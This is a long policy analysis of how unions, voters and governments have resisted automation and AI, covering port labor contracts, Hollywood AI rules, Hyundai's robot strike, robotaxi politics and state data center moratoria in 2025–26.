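Longshoremen, the dockworkers who load and unload ships, had far more leverage on the Pacific coast of the United States. By 1960, their contracts and customs limited the size of loads and set the number of workers in each crew, which kept employers from getting the full benefit of new machinery. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), agreed to give up many of these rules for money.

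The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let the association's employers change working methods, use labor-saving devices and stop hiring workers they did not need. In return, the employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund would top up longshoremen's pay when new methods reduced their hours and would pay for benefits such as early retirement.

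The pay guarantee did not apply when hours fell because trade was slow, and if the fund ran short, the guarantees and benefits would shrink in proportion. The guarantee covered only longshoremen and clerks who were already fully registered, "minus attrition", so the employers' obligation would decline as people retired or left. Newer or casual workers faced the same machines but had no claim to the guarantee.

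The union also gave up much of its power to stop work. During a dispute, longshoremen had to keep working as directed unless there was a genuine risk to health or safety. When employers introduced a new method, they had to discuss crew size with the union, but if the two sides disagreed, employers could use their own number until the grievance process settled the matter. A stoppage that broke the agreement would reduce payments into the fund by up to $13,650 a day. The longshoremen did keep a ban on "speed up", which the agreement defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker.

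Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director, helped negotiate the plan, so he had some reason to judge its results generously. In a 1979 book quoted by Air Freight News, he wrote that longshoremen had mostly accepted the machinery, partly because it made the work easier, and that they had suffered only a temporary setback. By the early 1970s, the union was demanding a full week's work or pay for its members and more control over container handling, and it went on strike in 1971.

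The agreement slowed mechanization very little and was never meant to. It let the workers of the time trade their threat of refusal for income. In PMA (2019), a letter sent during a permit appeal over a Los Angeles terminal, the employers said that later West Coast contracts also allowed automation. At one terminal in Long Beach, driverless trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

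### Ports on the East Coast

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the East and Gulf coasts, tried to keep automated machines out of its ports. In October 2024, 45,000 of its members went on strike for three days. Their container ports handle more than half of American ocean imports, so the employers had good reason to settle quickly. They agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, taking the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, provided that the two sides agreed on automation by mid-January.

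The hardest issue was semi-automated cranes, which stack containers on the docks. Fortune (2024) reported that the existing contract barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and worker protections. The union wanted to withdraw its past concessions on these cranes, and employers argued that they needed the cranes to remain competitive while ports in China moved ahead, according to Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday*.

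In January 2025, the union got part of what it wanted. A person familiar with the talks told Fortune (2025) that the deal ruled out full automation and gave ports more freedom to introduce new technology, but required them to hire workers when they did. If the two sides cannot agree on a new technology, the question goes to arbitration, so the union no longer has the final say. Almost 99% of voting members approved the contract, which runs until September 30, 2030 (ILA, *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports*, 2025).

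The contract keeps terminals like the one in Long Beach off the East Coast for six years, but semi-automation continues. Labor Notes reports that the East Coast has three semi-automated terminals, one in New Jersey and two in Virginia, and that employers had been expanding job-cutting technology even under the old protections.

The pay raise also makes machines more attractive to employers. Replacing one person who works 2,000 hours a year at the top rate saves $78,000 a year at $39 an hour and $126,000 at $63. A machine that does this and costs $100,000 a year to own and run would have lost money before the strike but will save money by the end of the contract. When the union negotiates in 2030, employers will therefore have more to gain from automation than they did in 2024.

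### Hollywood writers and actors

American screenwriters were on strike for 148 days in 2023, and film and television actors for 118. Studios can keep operating for a while with finished scripts and completed shows, which may be one reason these strikes lasted months while the dockworkers' strike lasted only three days.

Writers and actors both won rules on how studios could use AI, but neither won a ban. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, a studio could not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or require a writer to use AI. It also had to tell writers when material it gave them came from AI. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed. The actors' contract required consent and payment before a studio made a digital replica of a performer.

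These terms protected credit and pay, and made it harder for a studio to save money by giving a writer an AI draft and paying only for a polish. They did much less for others in the business, such as illustrators, whose work the two contracts did not cover.

Most screenwriters move from one short job to another, so their success shows that workers can bargain over AI without a permanent employer, though they need a contract that covers the whole industry. Without one, a writer who refused an AI draft would have lost the job to somebody else.

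### Hyundai's robots

Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, controls Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. The group plans to use about 25,000 of the robots in Hyundai and Kia factories worldwide over the next few years. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's union warned that the company could not deploy a single one without the union's agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

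Hyundai Motor's union made jobs and conditions "related to AI" part of its annual wage demands. It also asked for a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit. In June, more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted for a strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

Union members began partial strikes in July and held their first full-day strike in ten years in August. Each worker was out for 60 hours, which disrupted the two-shift production lines for 120 hours. Industry estimates in the Korean business newspaper 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) put the losses at about 55,200 vehicles and at least 2.3 trillion won in sales. Hyundai's own estimate was more than 1 trillion won in lost sales, or about $720 million. On either estimate, the workers had considerable leverage. On the higher one, each hour a member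 was on strike cost the company nearly 1 million won in sales, or roughly $700. Hyundai hopes to make up some of the lost production later, so its final loss should be smaller.

People disagree about how much the strike was about robots. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) relays a press report that called it the first car plant stoppage anywhere over humanoid robots. Hyundai replied that the union's demands were about pay and working conditions and that the first Atlas robots would not start work until 2028, in the United States, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*. 헤럴드경제 lists base pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the main disagreements. But Lee (2026), in *Hyundai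 Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, counts new technology among the key issues that delayed a deal. The union probably cared about all of these, and a demand about robots gave it something to trade for money.

The settlement suggests that Hyundai's union traded away the veto over robots it had demanded in January, since the reported terms do not include one. Hyundai promised to share its progress on new technology with the union and to work with employees on changes in the industry. It agreed to hire 200 technical workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028, a total equal to about 1.3% of the union's membership. It also dropped ten damages claims against the union. The union estimated that the pay package was worth about 40 million won per member. About 62% of those who voted accepted the deal, and they made up a little under half of all members.

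The strike has had no visible effect on the robots' schedule. Hyundai's Atlas training and testing center, at its factory complex in the US state of Georgia, started pilot operations in June and was fully open by September 22, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. The Korean union can shut down lines in Ulsan, but it cannot call a strike in Georgia. The main test of its bargaining power will come when Hyundai tries to bring the robots to Korean factories, and by then the company may have several years of evidence about what they can do.

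### Robotaxis in Boston and New York

A strike by taxi and ride-hailing drivers against driverless cars would help their competitor, because passengers would have more reason to try a robotaxi. The company that runs the robotaxis doesn't employ the drivers, so it doesn't need their labor. The drivers' unions have pressured lawmakers instead.

In 2025, the Boston city council began considering an ordinance, backed by the Teamsters union, that would require a human safety operator in every self-driving vehicle. A company that must pay an operator in each robotaxi saves little in wages, so the rule would remove much of the reason to run one. In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxi services outside New York City. Drivers' and transit workers' unions opposed the plan, and Hochul withdrew it the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

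The withdrawal delayed a commercial launch without a strike. But this depended on the law already restricting robotaxis, so the unions only had to prevent a change. In states that already permit driverless services, drivers would have to persuade lawmakers to take away services that passengers use and companies have paid for.

### What each dispute slowed

| Workers | Main demand on automation | Source of leverage | Result | What it slowed |
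|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast dockworkers | No automation that costs jobs | Stopping imports | Full automation barred, hiring required with new technology | Full automation, until 2030 |
| Hollywood writers and actors | Limits on AI scripts and digital replicas | Stopping new productions | Rules on consent, credit and pay | Some substitution for writers and actors |
| Hyundai workers | No robots without agreement | Stopping car production | Shared information, 500 hires, higher pay | Nothing visible by September 2026 |
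| Drivers in New York | No commercial robotaxis | Votes in the legislature | Governor withdrew the proposal | Commercial launch outside New York City |

The size of the strike explains little of the difference. Hyundai's workers cost their employer a great deal but have not yet visibly slowed automation, while New York's drivers did not strike at all. Whether the machines have to operate where the workers have power seems to matter more. A port terminal cannot move to another coast without losing its customers, and a robotaxi has to drive in New York to carry passengers there. A carmaker, by contrast, can introduce its robots on another continent first.

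### Dismissals in Chinese law

Chinese workers cannot form independent unions, but some have challenged dismissals under ordinary employment law. The law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities published in December 2025, a company had automated its map data collection and dismissed a worker who did that job. Arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and did not count as such a change. A court in Hangzhou ruled against a similar dismissal in 2026.

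These rulings make replacing workers more expensive, but employers can still install the system. An employer that loses the case may only have to pay compensation. If the compensation equals a year's wages and the software costs almost nothing to run, the company recovers the money in about a year. The rulings may matter more to a small firm that cannot afford the compensation, or to a company that wants to replace hundreds of people at once. They do not help people the company never hired.

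### Where workers cannot bargain

Most office workers have neither a union nor a contract that mentions AI. Those with a union tend to raise AI alongside other demands. In May 2026, members of the New York Times Guild rallied for stronger AI protections, affordable health care, hybrid work and higher pay, as shown in a photograph accompanying Smith (2026), *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*. Smith thinks tech workers need forms of organizing that go beyond labor law and workplace complaints. An employee acting alone can refuse to use a new system, but a manager can usually give the task to someone else.

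Freelancers also face a legal obstacle, because American competition law generally treats them as separate businesses. Illustrators or translators who agree among themselves to refuse AI-related work risk being accused of price-fixing. Clients can stop sending freelancers work without dismissing them or announcing the change, and a freelancer may not find out whether the client turned to AI or to a cheaper rival.

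Even a successful strike at an offshore call center may not put pressure on the company that decides whether to automate the work. For example, a bank may hire a contractor in another country to answer its phones. If the contractor's staff strike, the bank can move the work to a different contractor or to a chatbot.

Employers can also reduce their staff without dismissing anyone. If 30% of a call center's workers leave each year and the company doesn't replace them, the number left after two years is

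0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

of the original staff. In an office where only 10% leave each year, 81% would remain. High turnover, which already makes it difficult to organize a workplace, therefore also lets an employer automate quickly without a confrontation. The people who lose most are those who would have applied for the vacant jobs, and they have no labor to withhold from a company that never hired them.

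A union that only protects its current members from dismissal may have far fewer members and much less bargaining power in ten years. The better contracts address this weakness by requiring employers to hire. The East Coast ports have to hire when they modernize, and Hyundai has to add 500 people, whereas the West Coast agreement of 1960 let the registered workforce shrink.

### Counting lost jobs

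The most widely quoted count of American jobs lost to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It tallies the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Cameron reports that employers had cited AI for 121,401 cuts through October 2026, about a fifth of the year's total. The only reason they cited for more cuts was general economic conditions, with 130,531.

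Employers announced most of the AI-related job cuts early in the year. By the end of June, they had attributed more than 100,000 cuts to AI, nearly double the figure for all of 2025, according to *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with civil society groups. At most about 21,000 more followed from July through October, with only 1,265 in October. At the pace of the first half, those four months would have added more than 65,000. The slowdown could mean that employers were replacing fewer people or had become more reluctant to mention AI. A few very large announcements early in the year could also explain it.

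Employers' claims that AI is the reason for job cuts deserve some suspicion. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to tell investors that it is using AI rather than admit its mistake, a practice that critics call "AI-washing". Kate Fortmueller, a researcher at Georgia State University who studies film and television labor, told Cameron that AI often seems to be a convenient excuse for cuts that executives want to make to raise the share price.

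But the count also leaves out canceled vacancies, freelancers who get less work, and contractors abroad. A company may also not mention AI, to avoid a fight with its remaining staff. The true number of jobs lost to AI could be well below or well above 121,401, and a better count of announcements would not settle this. Researchers would need to compare similar employers that adopted AI at different times and count all the work they paid for, including work by outside suppliers.

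Economists at Goldman Sachs saw no wave of AI layoffs by November 2026. They expected employers to hire and fire few people through 2027, with AI displacing more people in later years. They also warned that the full effect might not appear until a recession, since employment in routine occupations fell sharply in past recessions and did not recover. Workers would have little bargaining power in a recession, because an employer with too few orders loses little from a strike.

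### Whether the deals reach AI developers

The port, Hollywood and Hyundai agreements bind the companies that deploy automation. None requires an AI developer to hold back a model or to ask workers before releasing one. The Writers Guild's 2023 contract did not settle whether studios could let others train AI on writers' scripts. The guild only reserved the right to argue that they could not.

Hyundai's union bargained with Hyundai Motor over its members' jobs. Boston Dynamics, the robot maker controlled by Hyundai Motor's parent group, can still improve Atlas and sell it to other manufacturers. Robotaxis are closer to an exception because Waymo, the best-known operator, both develops the driving software and runs the service. A law that keeps its cars off the road affects the developer directly, but it would close only one market, and Waymo could keep improving the software in other cities.

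A developer of general-purpose models loses very little when one deployer agrees to its staff's demands. Suppose customers who account for a tenth of a developer's sales sign contracts that halve their use of AI. The developer loses 5% of its sales if nobody else buys what those customers would have used. But Sevilla found that demand for AI models is growing faster than the computing capacity to run them, so somebody else probably would buy it, and the automation would then happen in a workplace without a union.

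Workers could influence AI developers more effectively by bargaining across whole industries, which would restrict many of the developers' customers at once. This idea had some support at a July 2026 workshop in Washington, where 46 people from AI developers, unions, civil society and international organizations discussed how to prepare for different rates of job loss. The organizers' report, Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026), observes that people who build AI systems rarely meet those who represent the affected workers. Wider collective bargaining coverage was among the more popular proposals for the United States, and some participants discussed state-level experiments with sector-wide agreements.

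The workshop produced no binding commitments. In discussions of policy outside the United States, participants most strongly resisted a proposal to pause AI agents already in use to review their effects. They preferred to address the risks before deployment, through design and regulation. Unions also get the best results when they bargain before automation is introduced, but office workers may not learn about a new AI system until the day their employer starts using it.

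## How public unease becomes law

Office workers who cannot strike over AI can still vote, but public disapproval leads to restrictions only if it passes four stages. It has to matter enough to change some people's votes, a politician has to see something to gain from it, a governor or legislature has to adopt a measure, and an agency has to enforce it. In 2026, opposition to data centers passed all four stages in Texas, while fear of losing work to AI barely passed the first anywhere in the country.

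### Disapproval and salience

Most polls on AI measure whether people view it positively or negatively. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2025, half said they were more concerned and a tenth more excited.

Opposition to data centers is broader. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026, *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*). Opposition also seems to be growing. In a University of Pennsylvania poll, it rose from 49% in March 2026 to more than 60% by August for new local data centers, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarizes press reports.

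These answers don't show how much AI matters to people compared with rent or health care when they vote. Political scientists call this salience, and for AI it was low in the spring of 2026. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Hall, 2026) cites an April Fox News poll that asked Americans to name the most important issue in their own words, and at most 1% named AI. In a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose, AI was not among the top 20 issues, though as of January its importance was rising faster than any other issue's.

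The Fox question is a demanding test of public concern because each person names only one issue. Someone who answers "the cost of living" may be thinking of an electric bill that they blame on a data center.

An issue can also be worth a candidate's attention when few people vote on it, if opinion is lopsided. Suppose 70% of a state's voters oppose data centers and 20% favor them, and 2% of each group will vote on that issue alone. A candidate who calls for a pause attracts 1.4% of the electorate and repels 0.4%, for a net gain of one percentage point. If 10% of each group voted on the issue alone, the gain would be five points, even though nobody had changed sides. The candidate still has to weigh that gain against the industry's campaign spending.

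### Hall's forecast

In May 2026, the political economist Andrew Hall argued that Americans were anxious about AI but were not yet making the concrete, punitive demands that would amount to a backlash. He pointed to the issue's low salience, the modest bills in state legislatures, and disagreement between the parties. Voters in both parties support regulating AI in general, but when pollsters ask about particular economic measures, Democrats want much more intervention than Republicans.

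Hall predicted that the backlash would start if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blamed AI. He calls the number "obviously arbitrary" but supports it with recent estimates suggesting that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each one-point rise in unemployment. A two-point rise could therefore turn a 51–49 victory into a 49–51 defeat.

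The evidence for that relationship comes mostly from periods when a weak economy raised unemployment. In the scenario that worries Hall, people lose their jobs while the economy booms, and voters might react quite differently. They might also react sooner. Hall cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, who found that people judge the economy partly by what happens to others like them. If AI eliminated many jobs in one profession or city, friends and relatives of the unemployed could be angry long before the national unemployment rate moved two points.

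The trigger may also never come. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly.

### The halt in Texas

Texas restricted data centers without any such rise in unemployment. In November 2025, its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, declared the state the epicenter of AI development while announcing a $40 billion investment by Google. The following July, his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, called for a ban on new approvals until the legislature passed new laws. She complained that data centers were using up water and electricity while "the people have no say" (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Her campaign also ran an advertisement blaming rising electric bills on Abbott's approvals and his donors with ties to AI.

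On August 3, Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the main Texas grid. None could be approved until the audit was finished, and nobody knew how long it would take, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. Parekh reports that the halt affected some 1,800 proposed data centers. President Trump called it a mistake. Later that month, Abbott told a television interviewer that developers had moved into communities without first winning support, which is close to saying they had no social license.

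The order was easy to enforce because large data centers already needed permission from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid. ERCOT had just set up a process, Batch Zero, for studying many connection requests together. Companies had applied by July 10 and expected ERCOT to classify their projects on August 7. Instead, ERCOT postponed the study, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm. ERCOT must also refuse to connect any project that does not meet the audit's requirements. A data center that generates all its own power may avoid the halt, since the order concerns grid connections.

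Hinojosa therefore got much of what she wanted three months before the election, which she then won. She wants a moratorium to last until the legislature meets in January 2027, so Abbott's pause could continue under her, according to *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026).

### The November elections

Voters in Georgia and Maine also elected Democratic governors, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, who had called for pauses on data centers. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the Public Service Commission, which regulates electric utilities, for the first time since 1996. They had taken two of its five seats in special elections in 2025, after data centers' effect on bills became an issue, and they won a third in November. When Ruddock wrote, three days after the vote, Kansas and Alaska also looked likely to elect governors who favored moratoriums.

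These results count against part of Hall's forecast. Candidates won after calling for a moratorium, which is a concrete restriction, while Goldman Sachs economists still saw no wave of AI layoffs. Hall also wrote in May that there was no evidence yet that Senator Bernie Sanders's AI policies were concrete, but Sanders had already introduced a bill for a national data center moratorium in March.

Hall had anticipated the objection, though. He called data centers only one facet of AI and saw merit in the journalist Matthew Yglesias's argument that opposition to them is mainly the usual dislike of having something built nearby. Hall expected real job losses to lead to demands for bans on AI in particular sectors, for workers' consent before automation and for far higher taxes on AI companies. The winners' pledges to pause data centers resemble none of these. The elections therefore show that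 people will demand restrictions on data centers without mass unemployment, but not whether they will demand restrictions on automation under the same conditions.

The elections may not have been about AI. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) observe in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the campaign's headline issue. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so the new governors in Texas, Georgia and Maine belonged to a party doing well nationally for many reasons. Ruddock also acknowledges that affordability was on many voters' minds.

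Texas offers strong evidence for this reading. *Gina Hinojosa puts ERCOT on notice as Texas braces for winter* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Hinojosa promised to freeze rates and said electric bills were among the complaints she heard most often. Residential electricity prices in the state have risen by about 30% in five years, so the power that now costs a typical household $181 a month would have cost about $139 before the increase. Data centers are unlikely to account for all of that $42 difference, but they are a more visible target than the cost of fuel or power lines.

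Candidates' positions can't show whether voters were reacting to proposed data centers or to higher electric bills, because rivals often agreed. Abbott had halted approvals and still lost. In Michigan's Senate race, the Republican candidate also backed a pause, and Republican Vivek Ramaswamy pledged one in Ohio. A better test would compare counties in the same state that had similar increases in electric bills, some with a proposed data center and some without. If the swing against the incumbent was no larger in the counties with a proposal, prices would be the better explanation.

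Voters' motives don't currently matter to a developer waiting for a connection in Texas, but they may affect how long the halt lasts, because new rules on who pays could satisfy people who object only to their bills.

### What happened to the moratorium bills

State legislators have had little success passing moratoriums on data center development. During the 2025–26 sessions, they introduced moratorium bills in 15 states, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). By July, the bills had failed in Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin.

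Maine came closest to enacting the country's first statewide moratorium. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have banned data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, although she agreed that a moratorium was appropriate. According to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she objected that the bill made no exception for a $550 million data center planned at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had supplied about 22% of the town's tax base. Mills expected the project to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

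The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, replied that nobody had proved the project would create those jobs, and that Jay's officials had learned of the project only after she introduced her bill. On April 29, the Maine House voted 72–65 to override the veto (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*), 20 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Mills did sign a separate law that bars data centers from the state's business development tax incentives. Since Pingree has called for a pause, a similar bill would have a better chance in 2027.

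Vermont's legislature also passed a moratorium bill, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, saying existing rules were enough. The attempt to override the veto failed too, according to ION Analytics.

In New York, legislators voted on June 4 to pause state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for a year. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower order that applies only above 50 megawatts. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes the order as the first statewide moratorium in the country. But New York had almost no large data centers, according to Izaguirre's *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* (2026). Hochul gave up much less investment than Abbott did three weeks later.

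Governors have been able to act where legislatures failed because they need only their own signature and control of an agency whose permission developers require. For opponents, an order is less durable than a statute because a later governor can usually withdraw it just as easily.

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, used an order to strengthen local communities' power to refuse data centers instead of imposing a statewide halt. Since August 18, the state has withheld its permits from a data center until the project has every local approval it needs. McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026), an overview by a law firm that advises developers, says this effectively gives local communities a veto. The order also makes developers of projects above 25 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades those projects require.

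Laws about who pays for data centers have passed much more easily than moratoriums. Alabama, Florida, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Tennessee adopted laws in 2026 to keep data centers' costs off other customers' bills. In Tennessee, a utility that wants to raise rates must first publish a written finding that data centers are not the cause. Other states have reduced subsidies. Arizona paused new tax incentives for data centers for three years, and Virginia began taxing the electricity they use.

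The same pattern holds in Congress. In July, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to protect electricity customers from data centers' costs. The national moratorium proposed by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had only been introduced by September, according to McGuireWoods. These choices fit the view that voters care most about their electricity bills, although legislators may also prefer cost rules because such rules let construction continue.

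### Laws about AI at work

Few laws restrict what employers do with AI, and those that exist mostly concern decisions about workers. Hall used AI agents to compile a dataset of AI bills from three years of state legislative sessions. Most of the labor bills would limit how employers use AI to monitor workers or automate decisions such as hiring and firing. Democrats sponsored most of these bills, while Republicans preferred bills to collect data on job losses and coordinate workforce planning.

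Some limits on automated decisions have become law. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, firing and similar decisions, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone.

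Such laws wouldn't stop an employer from replacing people with AI. A manager who personally decides to close a department because software can do its work has not made an automated decision, and the dismissals need not discriminate against anyone.

Hall found no state or federal bill that addressed mass displacement with the kind of populist measures he expects from a backlash. The closest existing restrictions are narrow, such as the New York rules that have kept commercial robotaxis off the road. Low salience is one reason, but job replacement is also much harder to regulate than a data center, which has an address, an owner and a grid connection that an official can refuse. A law against replacing workers would have to identify which jobs were lost to software, and an employer could often avoid it by leaving vacancies unfilled.

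### Federal preemption

A state that passes a strict AI law may not be able to keep it. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI rules through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three attempts, none of which is a statute.

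An executive order of December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

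Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws. But states may back down before a court decides. Colorado's 2024 act covered AI used in important decisions about people, including hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any ruling, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Butler's group said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure on Colorado, though their timing alone doesn't prove they caused the change.

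Congress could preempt state laws with much less legal doubt. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced on July 23, the FRONTIER Act, would set national requirements for the largest AI developers. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate deployers and users.

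As written, the bill would let states restrict how employers replace workers, unless courts interpreted "developer" broadly enough to include some employers. None of these federal measures targets zoning or electricity rates, where governments have been moving in the opposite direction. South Dakota's 2026 law, for example, forbids the state to override local limits on data centers.

By early December 2026, Congress had not preempted any state AI laws. On November 19, Trahan proposed making the FRONTIER Act a federal minimum that would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats will control both chambers from January and could advance that version. To enact it, they would still need the signature of a president who wants fewer state rules, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

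## Does the mining model predict resistance to AI?

Governments have restricted data centers far more than workplace AI, although Americans tell pollsters they are uneasy about both. Research on mines and power projects predicts part of this difference. The table compares that research's predictions with what has happened with data centers, workplace automation and AI software (the models and apps people use directly). "Borne out" means only that events fit the prediction, though they may have happened for another reason.

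| Prediction | Data centers | Workplace automation | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair approval increases resistance | Partly borne out: secrecy angers residents | Untested | Untested: usually nothing to approve |
| Visible local gains reduce resistance | Partly borne out | Borne out: dockworkers accepted machines for pay | Partly borne out: frequent users expect less harm |
| Resistance peaks before approval | Contradicted in towns that later voted officials out | Mixed: unions bargain early, but rioters broke working threshing machines | Untested |
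| Established groups organize more and win more | Partly borne out in Virginia | Borne out: unions won the main concessions | Untested |
| A second facility meets less resistance | Contradicted in Virginia | Contradicted at East Coast ports | Untested |
| Other firms' bad conduct hurts a newcomer | Partly borne out | Untested | Untested |
| Resistance grows as quiet sites run out | Borne out in timing, doubtful in cause | Untested | Untested: no sites |
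| Dislike alone produces little resistance | Borne out | Borne out: most office workers have no way to bargain | Borne out: critics keep using AI |

### Where the predictions hold for data centers

People often complain about how officials approve data centers. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts on data centers and analyzed the arguments against the centers. Contested siting and secrecy made up 34.2% of those arguments, second to water, power and other resources at 42.8%. Reddit users may differ from the people who attend hearings, and the researchers' rules counted any post reporting a rejected data center as opposition, even if its author took no side.

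Residents of Rapides Parish, Louisiana, came to distrust local officials who had negotiated with the developer Applied Digital under nondisclosure agreements, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). But secrecy is too common to explain why only some towns fight data centers. Bisnow cites a survey in which 25 of 31 local officials in Virginia had signed such agreements. A proper test of procedural fairness would compare similar projects, some negotiated openly and others in secret.

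Expected gains seem to matter too. In a November 2025 poll, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought a large data center would create long-term jobs in their area, and the public was evenly divided on having one there. By August 2026, opposition was much higher and people had less faith in the benefits. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), from Pew Research Center, reports that the share who thought data centers were mostly bad for local jobs had risen from 15% to 24% since January, and the share who thought they were mostly bad for local tax revenue had risen from 12% to 21%.

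Many opponents might accept payment. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia, asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said they would need more than $1 million. The offer was hypothetical, so the median may be a poor guide to what people would accept.

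The prediction about second facilities fails in northern Virginia, where residents who know data centers well have fought new ones hard. Supporters of the mining model could reply that the prediction excludes places where the first facility did damage, and Loudoun County's residents might well say that theirs did. But an exception that broad makes the prediction difficult to refute.

The model also fails on site choice. About 87% of existing American data centers are in urban areas, but two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas, according to Pew figures in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Opposition grew as the industry moved, as the model predicts. But the Japanese planners whom Aldrich studied chose places with few organized groups and declining farm employment because they expected less resistance there. Perhaps American developers expanded too quickly to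 choose sites as carefully, or campaigns elsewhere showed rural residents how to organize.

Public opinion alone does little to determine where counties adopt bans. Support for a statewide ban is similar in Texas and Michigan, but Caltech researchers found bans in 12 Michigan counties and only one Texas county. Texas counties have very little power over zoning, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

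### Rival explanations for the opposition

The simplest alternative to the social license account is that people dislike having anything large built nearby. If so, they should oppose a data center as much as any other large industrial building, whatever its purpose.

That was roughly true in late 2025. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes the November poll, which scored support from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. Nine months later, the idea no longer fit. A poll by the research firm Public First, reported in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), subtracted opposition from support for ten kinds of local development. A warehouse scored +21, a power plant or other electric infrastructure +2, and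 a data center −20. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wants more data centers, so it had no obvious reason to make them look unpopular.

Distance also matters less than this explanation suggests. Axios reports that in an April Pew poll, living near an existing or planned data center had little effect on people's views. But people object more when asked to imagine one close by. In Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 65% opposed a data center in their area and at least 73% opposed one near their home.

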